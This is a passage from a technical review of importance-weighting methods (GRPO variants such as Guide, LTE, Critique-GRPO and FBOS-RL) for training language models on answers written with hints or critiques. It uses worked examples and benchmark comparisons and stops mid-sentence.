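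| Answer | Reward | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 |
| B | 1 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| C | 0 | 0.949 | 0.10 | 9.49 |

With feedback, the model is right 90% of the time. The weighted mean reward is

0.40 × 0.125 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.002 × 1 + 0.10 × 9.49 × 0 = 0.051

and 0.051 is the success rate of the unassisted model.

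A typical batch of 1,000 answers written with feedback contains 400 copies of A, 500 of B and 100 of C. Weighting changes these counts to 50, 1 and 949, which are the average counts the model would produce in 1,000 answers without feedback. B's share of the successes falls from 56% to 2%. A developer who trained on the unweighted successes would mostly teach the model to write B.

### The denominator

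*Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang et al., 2025) uses "calibrate" for the choice of denominator. A calibrated ratio divides by the answer's probability under the distribution it was sampled from. If the model wrote the answer with a hint in its prompt, the denominator is the answer's probability given the prompt with the hint.

GRPO's ordinary ratio would use the original prompt in both the numerator and the denominator, so it would be 1 for every token before the first update. In the three-answer example, the estimated success rate would then be 0.90, and answer B would still make up 56% of the successes. Training would push the unassisted model toward the feedback-conditioned policy's mix of answers.

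Tang and colleagues' own method retries problems where all the model's rollouts failed. The new prompt lists the model's wrong answers with a warning not to repeat them, and the model is then trained on any correct answers. Their formula divides by the token's probability under the hinted prompt, but in the experiments they set the denominator to 1 to save computation, so a token's ratio is its probability without the hint. This rule still favors plausible answers but no longer satisfies the identity. If A, B and C were single tokens, B would still make up only about 2% of the weighted successes, but the weighted mean reward would be 0.02 instead of 0.051.

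When Tang and colleagues instead treated hinted answers as ordinary GRPO samples, their 4-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 39.62 to 38.11. In another test, they set the importance ratio to 1, and the model learned almost nothing. That result is hard to interpret because the gradient in GRPO's objective reaches the weights through the ratio, so replacing the ratio with a constant may have removed the training signal along with the correction.

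### The same gradient on average

The identity also limits what exact re-weighting can achieve, because the expected gradient is the same as in ordinary sampling without feedback. Feedback changes how often good answers appear in a batch, but the weights cancel that change on average.

In the example, 1,000 answers written without feedback contain about 50 copies of A, each at full weight. With feedback, there are 400 copies, each at one eighth of the weight, so the total push toward A is the same. Feedback helps when batches are small, because a group of eight unassisted answers has a 66% chance of containing no success (0.949⁸), while a group of eight written with feedback almost always contains one. Using the exact ratio replaces occasional large pushes toward A with frequent small ones, but it also puts large weights on C, which can make the estimate noisy.

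For very rare answers, even this benefit is small. If the unassisted model writes a certain proof once in a million attempts and a hint raises that to one in two, the proof appears in half of the samples, each time with an importance weight of 0.000002. Any method that teaches the model the proof quickly from these samples must depart from the exact ratio, intentionally or not.

### Plausible answers and sound ones

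C, the wrong answer, has the largest ratio in the table. The ratio compares how likely an answer is under the two prompts, and only the reward measures whether the answer is good. If a weak test accepts a faulty program that the unassisted model often writes, re-weighting will not reduce the program's influence.

The ratio is also not a reliable test of whether an answer uses hidden information. In the earlier example of tied customers, the alphabetical version has a ratio of 0.5/0.99, so it keeps about half of its weight even though nothing in the request favours it. The multiplication example has the opposite problem. The question determines the product, but for a model that cannot multiply, the ratio is only about 0.1 for each middle digit. Over several digits, a sound answer can end up with less weight than B.

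Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, use the ratio to judge hints. They define the "hint reliance" of an answer as −log w(y), so that A has a reliance of 2.08, B of 6.21 and C of −2.25. They then average it over the correct answers that a hint produces. If p is the success rate without the hint, p_h the success rate with it, and ρ the average reliance, their first proposition is

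ρ = log( p_h / p ) + D( correct answers with hint ‖ correct answers without hint )

where D is the KL divergence. Since D cannot be negative, it follows that p ≥ p_h × exp(−ρ).

In the three-answer example, the reliance ρ is 4.38, of which 2.87 comes from the difference in success rates and 1.51 from the shift toward B. The bound guarantees an unassisted success rate of at least 0.9 × exp(−4.38), or 1.1%, when the true rate is 5.1%. A weaker hint that led to A 40% of the time and never to B would have a reliance of 2.08 and a guaranteed rate of 5%. The weaker hint produces fewer successes, but the success rate falls by a smaller factor when it is removed.

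Xia and colleagues train a separate model to write hints, and reward it for hints that have low reliance and lead to a mixture of right and wrong answers. Their example of a good hint is "try factoring the left-hand side". A hint that supplies the factorisation does the important step for the model, so the resulting answers are less likely without the hint. The answering model still trains with the chosen hint in its prompt, so the ratio affects which hints the model is given but does not weight its updates.

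The proposition compares two success rates of the same model at the same point in training, so it does not predict how much training will raise p. It also implies that reliance is high for hard questions. If the unassisted model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and a hint makes it succeed half the time, ρ is at least log 500, or 6.2, however the hint is worded. In practice, Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the length of the answer. This makes scores comparable between long and short answers, but the guarantee does not apply to the divided score.

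### An early version without computable weights

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) introduced importance sampling to the work on written feedback. In its method, imitation learning from language feedback, a model writes a first answer, a person criticises it, and a model writes several refinements. The developer then fine-tunes the original model to produce the best refinement from the original prompt.

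Their derivation starts from an ideal distribution p\*(y), proportional to exp(βR(y)), which favours high-quality answers more strongly as β grows. They want the model to match p\* but cannot sample from it, so they sample refinements from a proposal distribution q and weight each one by p\*(y)/q(y). The numerator is therefore a distribution of good answers, not the unassisted model's distribution. Exact weights would not favour answers that are plausible under x₀, because A and B earn the same reward and p\* gives them equal probability.

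Scheurer and colleagues also could not compute the weights, because the proposal q(y) sums over every first answer the model might have written and every comment a person might have made on it. They could sample from q but not evaluate its probability. They assumed that q was the same for all refinements, reasoning that the high quality of human feedback made the samples equally good. They then let β go to infinity, which puts all the weight on the best refinement and reduces the method to ordinary fine-tuning on selected answers. The ratio w(y) avoids the sum by conditioning on the one first answer and critique that were in the prompt.

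Selecting among several refinements achieved what the weights could not. The task was to summarise Reddit posts. For each post, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 wrote five refinements, and the same model judged whether each incorporated the feedback. Scheurer and colleagues averaged the probability of "Yes" over five wordings of the question and kept the refinement with the highest score. Human evaluators preferred the chosen refinement to a randomly chosen one 56.0% of the time, with a standard error of 3.0 points. Picking the longest refinement did better, at 65.0%, but Scheurer and colleagues regarded this as a trick specific to the task. Asking whether a text has incorporated the feedback could also favour answers like B. The risk is smaller for summaries, because the post usually contains whatever a critic says is missing.

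Fine-tuning on the chosen refinements matched or beat fine-tuning on human-written summaries. When Scheurer and colleagues also used a model of human preferences to pick the best of 64 summaries, evaluators preferred the selected summary to the human-written one about 50.8% of the time.

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, extended the method to short Python programs, again assuming a constant q. The selection was much more dependable here because they kept only refinements that passed all the unit tests. The fine-tuned model solved 36% of the test problems on its first try. In the abstract, they compare this with the 22% that the same model solved after fine-tuning on the data set's reference programs. The model solved 26% without any fine-tuning, so the gain over the starting model is ten percentage points.

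### Guide

*Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025) adds the calibrated ratio to GRPO in a method called Guide. The model first writes eight answers to the plain problem. If all eight are wrong, it writes eight more with a hint in the prompt, and Guide computes advantages over all sixteen answers as one group.

GPT-4o wrote the hints from reference solutions and was told to give three to five increasingly direct pointers without revealing key steps. In one problem, the corners of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4 move one after another, each parallel to the opposite side. The new triangle is also a right triangle, with one leg of 1, and the task is to find the other leg. Without a hint, the model wrongly assumed that the two triangles were similar and answered 4/5. Given the hint that such movements do not change the area,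 the model set the original area of 6 equal to half of 1 × x and found the correct answer, 12.

For a token oₜ in a hinted answer, the ratio is

π_θ(oₜ | x₀, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁) / π_old(oₜ | x₁, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

where x₁ is the problem with its hint and π_old has the weights that wrote the answer. This corrects for the missing hint and for policy lag together, although only token by token. Guide also reshapes the ratios so that unlikely tokens count for more.

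#### The theorem

Nath and colleagues prove that one small training step with Guide improves the unassisted model more than a step with GRPO, provided that hinted answers have a positive advantage on average. With step size η, k rollouts, unassisted success rate p_q on problem q, and average advantages A_q for plain answers and Ã_q for hinted ones, the expected improvements are

GRPO: η Σ_q A_q p_q²

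Guide: η Σ_q [ A_q p_q² + (1 − p_q)ᵏ Ã_q p_q ]

The factor (1 − p_q)ᵏ is the chance that all plain rollouts fail and the model gets a hint. The last factor, p_q, matters just as much because it reduces the benefit of a hint to zero on problems that the unassisted model never solves. With k = 8 and the same Ã_q for every problem, the product of the two factors is as follows.

| Unassisted success rate p_q | Chance that all eight fail | Chance × p_q |
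|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.992 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.923 | 0.009 |
| 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.043 |
| 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The extra gain peaks at a success rate of one in nine. At one in a thousand, the model almost always gets a hint, but the extra gain is about as small as at one in two. This agrees with the identity, which implies that hints cannot add much to the average gradient for answers that are very rare without them.

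The proof's GRPO term has the factor p_q² in the main text but p_q times the squared length of a gradient in the appendix. One lemma also states that, for every answer, the gradient with the hint equals w(y) times the gradient without it. This is false in general, because the gradients for the same answer can point in different directions after two different prompts. The identity holds only for averages.

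When all the plain rollouts for a problem fail, Guide adds a second batch. By the identity, the gradient from this batch, with exact importance weights, is on average the ordinary gradient for that problem, so Guide in effect gives hard problems more influence. A second batch of plain rollouts would have the same average effect, apart from differences in how GRPO normalises rewards, but would usually contain fewer successes.

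Nath and colleagues did not test extra plain rollouts, but Tang and colleagues did in their own setting. With an 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 43.99, GRPO with extra plain rollouts scored 41.72, and their hinted method scored 49.01. Hints improved the score, while extra sampling did not. Because Tang and colleagues set the ratio's denominator to 1, their comparison cannot show how much of the gain would remain under an exact correction.

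#### Results without hints

Nath and colleagues trained on about 94,000 mathematics problems and tested without hints on seven benchmarks. Pass@1 is the percentage of problems the model solves with a single answer, and pass@16 is the percentage it solves at least once in sixteen attempts. The macro-average weights each benchmark equally, and the micro-average weights each problem equally.

| Model and maximum length | Method | Pass@1, macro | Pass@1, micro | Pass@16, macro |
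|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 4K tokens | Guide | 51.03 | 70.66 | 70.15 |
| 7B, 4K tokens | GRPO | 49.34 | 69.59 | 67.06 |
| 7B, 8K tokens | Guide | 49.58 | 71.15 | 72.15 |
| 7B, 8K tokens | GRPO | 49.29 | 69.89 | 68.42 |
| 32B, 8K tokens | Guide | 56.26 | 74.47 + 1.89 = 76.36 | 74.08 |
| 32B, 8K tokens | GRPO | 52.87 | 74.47 | 71.84 |

Guide is ahead in every pair, but its gains in macro-average pass@1 vary widely, at 1.69, 0.29 and 3.39 points. Much of this variation comes from AIME 24, which has only 30 problems but counts for a seventh of the average. There, Guide was 10 points behind GRPO with the 7B model at 8K tokens and nearly 13 points ahead with the 32B model. The micro-average gains vary less, at 1.07, 1.26 and 1.89 points. Many of the reported error margins, which come from five runs, are zero, which suggests that one trained model was tested five times rather than that the training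 was repeated.

The 7B model had a macro-average of 38.43 before training. Fine-tuning it directly on the human-written reference solutions raised this only to 40.42, so the solutions were much more useful when turned into hints.

Another experiment by Nath and colleagues helps explain why the gains are modest. They trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with ordinary GRPO and sorted the newly solved problems by whether the original model could solve them within sixteen attempts. At every size, most of the progress came from problems it could already solve. Reinforcement learning mainly made existing successes more reliable, and p_q was already well above zero for those problems.

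#### The denominator and clipping in practice

In Guide, training became unstable when Nath and colleagues left the hint out of the ratio's denominator. They attribute this to the ratios misrepresenting the gradient, because the answers were generated from a prompt that included the hint. Tang and colleagues saw only a small loss from a similar change, and Song and colleagues found that removing the correction made training more stable. Leaving the hint out of the denominator therefore doesn't always make training unstable.

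With the hint in the denominator and GRPO's usual clipping, training diverged after about 50 steps. Removing the clipping solved the problem. According to Nath and colleagues, training diverged because clipping artificially inflates the small ratios of hinted answers.

This does not quite match GRPO's formula, in which clipping does not affect tokens with low ratios in correct answers. In wrong answers, clipping removes the gradient from tokens with ratios below 0.8, so the model stops learning to avoid them. Clipping does not limit large ratios when the advantage is negative, so a token like C, with a ratio of 9.49 in a wrong answer, keeps its full weight. Either effect could disrupt training, but the experiment does not show which one did.

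*Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) later successfully trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, with the option of running code. It keeps the hint in the denominator, citing Guide, and clips the ratio at the usual 0.8 and 1.2. Unlike Guide, it computes advantages separately for plain and hinted answers. Adding hints raised average accuracy on 13 benchmarks from 57.10% to 57.62% with a standard reward, and from 57.75% to 58.98% with a reward that discouraged unnecessary use of code. These comparisons add the hints and the ratio together, so they do not measure the benefit of the ratio itself.

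#### When to give the hint

Nath and colleagues also varied when the 7B model got a hint. Hinting after eight failures gave the macro-average of 51.03, and hinting whenever fewer than a quarter of the plain answers were correct gave about the same, 50.48. Hinting every time gave 40.97, only 2.54 points above the untrained model and 8.37 below GRPO without hints. Pass@16 also fell, from 70.15 to 60.03.

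The paper's proof that selective hinting is at least as good as constant hinting contains an algebra error. The correct difference between its two expressions shows that selective hinting is better only if hinted answers have a negative average advantage on problems that the model sometimes solves without a hint. The evidence for selective hinting therefore comes from the experiment.

Nath and colleagues conclude that too much guidance keeps the model from developing robust reasoning of its own. Under the identity, exactly weighted answers give the same average gradient with or without a hint, so constant hinting should have performed about as well as GRPO if Guide's correction were exact and its estimates precise. It scored more than eight points lower, which means that the token-level ratios were too inexact or too noisy, or both, to undo the effect of the hints.

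## Noisy weights, clipping and shaping

The exact importance ratio gives the right gradient on average, but each update uses only one small batch. If a few answers carry nearly all the weight, most batches contain none of them and produce gradients that are too small, while the occasional batch that contains one produces a gradient that is far too large. Developers limit the weights to reduce this noise, but doing so introduces some bias, which is an error in the average gradient.

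### Effective sample size

The second moment of the weights, E[w²], is the average squared weight over answers sampled with feedback. Since the weights average 1, the second moment equals 1 when they are all the same and grows as they become more unequal. The effective sample size of n answers is

n_eff = n / E[w²]

This is roughly the number of equally weighted answers that would be as informative. For answers A, B and C in the earlier example,

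E[w²] = 0.40 × 0.125² + 0.50 × 0.002² + 0.10 × 9.49² = 9.01

so 100 answers written with feedback are worth about 11. Almost the whole sum comes from C, the wrong answer that the model gives 95% of the time without feedback but only 10% of the time with it.

A group of eight answers has a 43% chance of containing no C (0.9⁸), and the weights in such a group don't reveal that C is missing. Developers usually estimate the effective sample size from the weights of the sampled answers, as (Σw)² / Σw². For four copies of A and four of B, the estimate is 4.1. If a C replaces one of the As, the estimate falls to 1.1, even though the group now represents the unassisted model better.

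### Rewards and baselines

The effective sample size depends only on the weights, but the gradient also depends on the rewards. Each answer contributes w(R − b) ∇ log π to the gradient, where b is the baseline. The table shows w(R − b) for three baselines and its mean square, a rough measure of noise. The last column shows the mean square for answers sampled without feedback, which all have a weight of 1.

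| Baseline b | A | B | C | Mean square, with feedback and weights | Mean square, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.051 |
| 0.051 | 0.119 | 0.002 | −0.48 | 0.029 | 0.048 |
| 0.90 | 0.013 | 0.0002 | −8.54 | 7.30 | 0.77 |

With a baseline of 0, C contributes nothing because its reward is 0, and the weighted answers give a less noisy gradient than unweighted ones. With a baseline of 0.90, C dominates and the weighted gradient is more than nine times as noisy by this measure. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which would be about 0.90 for a group written entirely with feedback. A developer could avoid most of this noise by subtracting the weighted mean reward of 0.051 instead.

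With exact weights, all three baselines give the same average gradient. Once the developer clips or reshapes the weights, the choice of baseline also affects the average direction of training.

### Long answers

For a whole answer, log w is the sum of one log-ratio per token. Suppose that, for answers sampled with feedback, the log-ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. Their mean must then be −s²/2, because the ratios average 1. Over T tokens, log w has a variance of Ts², and

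E[w²] = exp(Ts²)

With s = 0.1, removing the feedback typically changes a token's probability by about 10%. The second moment of the weights is then 2.7 for a 100-token answer and e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for a 1,000-token answer. By this measure, 22,000 answers of 1,000 tokens written with feedback are worth one written without it. At that length, the median weight is e⁻⁵, or 0.007, and the answers with the largest weights, about one in 1,300, account for half of the total weight.

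Real log-ratios are neither independent nor normal, and some vary more than others. In the Shortest Path example, nearly all of the difference was in the first token. This formula depends only on the total variance, so unequal variation matters little. For example, ten tokens with a standard deviation of 1 and 990 with no variation also give e¹⁰. Dependence between tokens can matter a great deal. It raises the second moment if an answer that starts with the critique's method keeps using wording that is unlikely without the critique, and lowers it if one unlikely token makes the rest of the answer easy to predict.

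A weaker result needs none of these assumptions:

E[w²] ≥ exp( D( π(· | x₀) ‖ π(· | x₁) ) )

where D is the KL divergence. For A, B and C, the divergence is 2.03 nats, so the second moment must be at least 7.6. In the example with 1,000 tokens, the divergence is 5 nats and the bound is 148. If feedback changes the distribution over whole answers by tens of nats, no choice of sample size that a developer could afford would make the exact weights useful.

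### One ratio per token

Most methods avoid this problem by weighting each token by its own ratio instead of the product. With s = 0.1, the second moment of a single token's ratio is only 1.01. However, per-token weighting introduces bias from both the tokens before the current one and the tokens after it.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a token-level ratio corrects the distribution of the next token after a given beginning, but not how often that beginning occurs. In "right, down, down, down", the last three tokens have ratios of 0.84 to 0.95, so they get nearly full weight even though the unassisted model starts with "right" only 5% of the time.

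Ignoring the ratios of later tokens can push training in the wrong direction. Suppose a model can start a proof with substitution or induction, and chooses each half of the time, with or without a critique. Substitution succeeds 90% of the time with the critique but only 1% without it, because a later step is hard. Induction succeeds 30% of the time in either case. The first token always has a ratio of 1, so token-level weighting favours substitution, which has an average reward of 0.9. The full product also includes the later step's ratio, 0.01/0.9, which reduces substitution's average weighted reward to 0.01 and favours induction. Choosing substitution helps the model without the critique only if it also learns the hard step.

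### Ways to limit the weights

Let r be the ratio for one token and A the advantage. The token's gradient weight is the number that multiplies A ∇ log π in the update. With the exact token-level ratio, this weight is r.

PPO and GRPO set the gradient weight to zero when clipping takes effect. This works for policy lag, where r starts at 1 and changes only as the model trains. But a ratio between two prompts can be far from 1 before any update. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, clipping drops tokens with ratios above 1.2 from the gradient in correct answers, even though these tokens are more likely without the feedback than with it. In wrong answers, it drops tokens with ratios below 0.8 and keeps those with large ratios, so it doesn't reduce the noise from C, and Guide diverged when it used clipping.

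CISPO, another reinforcement learning method, clips the ratio and then uses it as a fixed multiplier. As Yu and colleagues note, every token still contributes to the gradient, although clipping reduces the contribution of tokens above the upper limit. The upper limit therefore underweights tokens that are more likely under the unassisted model. A lower limit of 0.8 would raise a ratio of 0.01 to 0.8 and almost eliminate the preference for plausible tokens.

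Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe two older techniques from statistics. Flattening raises the ratio to a power η between 0 and 1, where 1 gives the exact ratio and 0 gives equal weights. A mixture denominator replaces the sampling distribution with a blend of the two distributions, so the weight becomes

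r / ( α + (1 − α)r )

which never exceeds 1/(1 − α).

Shaping replaces r with f(r) = r/(r + γ). It comes from LUFFY, a method for training on solutions written by stronger models. The gradient passes through f, so the gradient weight is r · f′(r) = γr/(r + γ)².

| Method | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 1 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact token-level ratio | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| PPO clipping, correct answer | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
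| PPO clipping, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| CISPO, upper limit 1.2 only | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| CISPO, limits 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Flattening, η = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Mixture denominator, α = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Shaping, γ = 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.0098 |

The rows for flattening and the mixture denominator treat the result as a fixed multiplier, as in CISPO.

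#### Flattening

Flattening with η = 0.5 greatly reduces the noise. In the 1,000-token example, the second moment falls from 22,000 to 12 once the developer rescales the weights to average 1. Flattening also introduces bias, because the weighted answers represent a policy partway between the one with feedback and the one without. In the three-answer example, B makes up 14% of the weighted successes, compared with 2% under exact weights and 56% under equal weights.

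Ackermann and colleagues use these techniques for a different shift, in which a reward model trained on an early policy's answers is used to score a later policy's answers. They retrain the reward model on the original answers, weighted by how likely the later policy is to write them. They also prove an error bound proportional to the largest possible weight, which is one reason to keep weights small.

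The paper's language-model experiments used η = 0.001 and α = 0.9. With η this small, even a weight of e⁵⁰ becomes 1.05, so the weights were nearly equal. On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6% with the paper's method. This is weak evidence for re-weighting, because the weights barely differed and the method also moves the reference policy for the KL penalty. In an ablation with one random seed, PPO scored 59.6%, moving the reference alone gave 67.5%, and the full method gave 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three.

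#### Mixture denominators

A mixture denominator adds no bias if the batch is a mixture. If the developer samples half of the answers without feedback and half with it, then π(y | x₀) divided by the average of an answer's two probabilities is the exact ratio for the batch as a whole. In the three-answer example, weighting every answer this way raises the effective sample size of 100 answers from 11 to 58. The weight of a whole answer never exceeds 2, however long the answer is.

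The noise is low mainly because the answers written without feedback now carry nearly all the weight. In the example with 1,000 tokens, a typical answer written without feedback gets a weight of 1.99 and a typical answer written with it gets 0.013, so the model still learns little from the answers written with feedback.

### Shaping favours unlikely tokens

Shaping with f(r) = r/(r + γ) weakens the importance ratio's intended filtering of tokens that are implausible without feedback. Although f increases with r, the gradient weight γr/(r + γ)² peaks at r = γ, where it is 0.25, and falls on both sides. With γ = 0.1, a token that is a hundred times less likely without feedback has the same gradient weight as one that is equally likely either way, and a token that is ten times less likely has about three times that weight.

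Shaping is useful because most tokens in a revised answer are routine, and the few that matter may be ones the unassisted model would not have chosen. In the Shortest Path example, the whole improvement depends on starting with "right" instead of "infeasible". The exact token-level ratio gives "right" a weight of 0.056, about a fifteenth of the weight of the tokens after it. Shaping gives "right" a gradient weight of 0.23, more than twice the 0.09 to 0.10 it gives the others.

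The drawback of shaping is that it also boosts tokens that are unlikely because they depend on information only the critique contains. A copied fact with a ratio of 0.056 gets the same boost as "right". If A, B and C were single tokens, shaping would raise B's share of the weighted successes from 2% to 9%. It would also give C a gradient weight of only 0.01, so the model would learn little from answers written with feedback about avoiding its most common mistake. Some filtering remains, since tokens with ratios far below γ still count for little. But the choice of γ now determines how unlikely a token can be before training ignores it, and γ cannot be derived from the importance-sampling identity.

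### Three methods that use shaping

Three methods apply this function with γ = 0.1 to answers written with feedback, but their inputs to it differ. The table shows the ratio each method used in practice and the method's average score without feedback, alongside that of ordinary GRPO.

| Method | Value passed to the shaping function | Test | GRPO | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTE, 4B model | Probability without the hint | Six mathematics benchmarks | 34.76 | 39.62 |
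| LTE, 8B model | Probability without the hint | Six mathematics benchmarks | 43.99 | 49.01 |
| Critique-GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B | Probability without the critique | Eight reasoning benchmarks | 41.18 | 47.08 |
| Critique-GRPO, Qwen3-8B | Probability without the critique | Eight reasoning benchmarks | 63.75 | 68.26 |
| FBOS-RL, Llama-3.1-8B | Probability without feedback ÷ probability with it | Travel planning | 65.2 | 68.7 |
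| FBOS-RL, Qwen3-14B | Probability without feedback ÷ probability with it | Travel planning | 84.2 | 87.4 |

#### LTE

After eight failures, LTE, the method by Tang and colleagues described earlier, lists the model's own wrong answers in the prompt for a second attempt. Correct answers from the second attempt replace randomly chosen failures, so the group still contains eight answers. If some of the first answers ran out of space, the second prompt may also include an instruction to be concise.

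Shaping did not help LTE here. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter model's average rose slightly, from 39.62 to 40.26, and the share of problems it solved at least once in several attempts rose from 55.61% to 57.23%. When shaping is removed, a token's gradient weight is its probability without the hint, so rare tokens count for very little. The extra weight that shaping gives these tokens was evidently unnecessary in LTE.

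When Tang and colleagues treated hinted answers as ordinary GRPO samples, they replaced the ratio, removed the shaping and added clipping all at once, so we can't tell which of these changes lowered the score.

#### Critique-GRPO

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce Critique-GRPO in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. The method collects a critique of every first answer but asks for revisions only when all the first answers to a problem are wrong. It then trains on first answers and revisions together, choosing correct revisions where possible. The best ratio was seven first answers to one revision. Using fewer first answers per revision made training less stable, which they attribute to the shift between the two distributions. But the objective as written averages first answers and revisions separately, so before shaping, the one revision counts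 as much as the seven first answers combined.

Critique-GRPO leaves the probability with the critique out of the ratio, so a token with probability p without the critique gets a weight of p/(p + 0.1). This makes little difference when the model with the critique was nearly certain of the token, because the omitted denominator is close to 1. For "right", the gradient weight is 0.22 instead of 0.23. The difference is larger when there are many good ways to phrase something. Suppose a sentence could start with any of ten words, each with a probability of 0.1 with or without the critique. The full ratio is 1 and the gradient weight is 0.083. Without the denominator, the ratio is 0.1 and the gradient weight is 0.25. Critique-GRPO therefore gives extra weight to ordinary variation in wording as well as to steps that the model needed the critique to find.

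In contrast to LTE, the largest gain in the ablation came from shaping, which raised the average on eight benchmarks from 43.95 to 47.08. Most of that gain came from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where the score rose from 45.0% to 62.5%, or seven more problems. The other seven benchmarks gained an average of 1.1 points, though accuracy on one of them, Minerva, fell from 41.0% to 36.8%.

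Zhang and colleagues intend shaping to reinforce unfamiliar correct revisions while "strongly penalizing unfamiliar incorrect ones". Their written objective does not penalize the incorrect ones this way, because it also clips the shaped value. With the usual lower limit of 0.8, a token in an incorrect revision has no gradient when p is below 0.4, so unfamiliar tokens receive no penalty.

The content of the critiques accounted for only part of the improvement. Critique-GRPO averaged 44.62 on Qwen2.5-7B when the critique said only that the answer was wrong, 45.30 when it added the correct answer, and 47.08 with a step-by-step critique. In a separate test on problems that an RL-trained model kept failing, step-by-step critiques led to a correct revision for 55% of problems, compared with 7% for critiques that gave only the answer. Some of these revisions may have been closer to copying than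 to correcting a mistake, because the step-by-step critiques sometimes included the correct method and the final answer.

#### FBOS-RL

*FBOS-RL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of the three that includes the feedback-conditioned probability in the denominator. For each task, the model writes eight plans. A rule-based checker describes what is wrong with each plan, and the model then writes eight revisions of each one. All 72 answers form one GRPO group for training the unassisted model. In a separate update, the 64 revisions train the model to use feedback, with the feedback in the prompt and the ordinary GRPO ratio.

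Because revisions make up a large share of the group, its mean reward depends mostly on how well the model does with feedback, which is the noisy case in the baseline table. Shaping limits the damage by reducing the gradient weight of tokens with very large ratios. The objective also clips the shaped value, r/(r + 0.1). This value is always below 1, so the upper limit never takes effect. But with a lower limit of 0.8, tokens with ratios below 0.4 have no gradient in answers with a negative advantage.

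The main test was TravelPlanner, where a plan passes only if it meets every constraint. The Llama model passed 0.43% of the tasks before training, 65.2% after GRPO and 68.7% after FBOS-RL. Both methods used the same number of rollouts per step, and GRPO's result shows that the model could learn most of the task without feedback. The main benefit of FBOS-RL was speed. It reached GRPO's best score with 1.52 times fewer rollouts on the Llama model and 2.13 times fewer on Qwen3-14B. Zhang and colleagues report relative improvements of 7.91% and 5.93% in the final pass rate, but the pass rates in their table imply 5.4% and 3.8%.

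FBOS-RL makes two updates per step, so the paper also compares it with GRPO given an extra update, and FBOS-RL still does better. Removing either of its two training objectives lowers its performance. The paper does not test the ratio or the shaping function separately.

#### The missing comparison

None of the three methods has an ablation that isolates the effect of the feedback-conditioned probability in the denominator. The gains in the table could therefore come from better answers in the training batch, the extra weight on unlikely tokens or the correction for the missing feedback. Tang and colleagues did test a ratio fixed at 1, but that may have removed the training signal as well. A clean test would keep the answers, advantages, clipping and shaping the same in two runs and use the feedback-conditioned probability in the denominator of only one. Shaping slightly hurt results in LTE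 and improved them in Critique-GRPO, although both methods apply it to nearly the same quantity. Their different models, hints or mixes of answers could explain this.

### Calibrated importance sampling

Yu and colleagues propose calibrated importance sampling to handle the numerical mismatch between training and generation software. The mismatch is usually small, but it can be large in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks for each token. A rounding difference can change which sub-networks the model uses, and this can greatly change the token's probability.

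Let p be a token's probability in the training software and q its probability in the generating software. The method measures their difference in log-odds:

ε = log( p/(1 − p) ) − log( q/(1 − q) )

The importance ratio is then

p/q = p + (1 − p)e^ε

In measurements by Yu and colleagues, the spread of ε hardly depended on the model's confidence. They therefore treat a given ε as equally unusual for every token and limit e^ε to 1 + λ, which is the same as limiting the ratio to 1 + λ(1 − p). With λ = 2.3, the limit on the ratio is 3.07 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 1.02 for one with a probability of 0.99.

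They trained three mixture-of-experts models and measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. On the smallest, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, the average was 30.99% with no correction, 32.48% with the exact ratio, 31.40% with a fixed limit of 2 and 34.78% with calibrated importance sampling. Calibrated importance sampling also had the highest average on the other two models, but its lead over the closest alternative was often small. On the smallest model, IcePop, which ignores tokens with ratios outside a fixed range, scored 34.18%.

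The exact ratio was noisy even for this mismatch. On the trained model, (1 − p)e^ε averaged 0.16, but its square averaged 22.9. Ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance, so the method limits only those. When Yu and colleagues also raised low ratios, average accuracy fell from 34.78% to 6.01%, below the model's 28.93% before training.

Calibrated importance sampling would need adapting to correct for removed feedback, because a large ε between two prompts may be the effect that the developer wants the model to learn, whereas a large ε between two programs is an error. For "right" in the Shortest Path example, ε is −5.1 because the critique corrected the first move. The method would leave that token's low ratio unchanged, so it would not help the model learn the move faster. It would reduce C's ratio from 9.49 to 1.12, which would remove most of the noise but also reduce C's share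 of the weighted answers from 95% to 69%.

The sharp loss from raising low ratios does not settle whether shaping is a mistake either. In numerical mismatch, a low ratio means only that the generating software overestimated a token's probability, but when the developer removes feedback, it can mark either a useful step the model has not learned or a detail it could not have known.

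## Training on improved answers without a ratio

The simplest way to use an answer written with feedback is to raise its probability under the original prompt and leave the importance ratio out. The developer samples y₁ from π(· | x₁), scores it as an answer to x₀, and moves the weights in the direction

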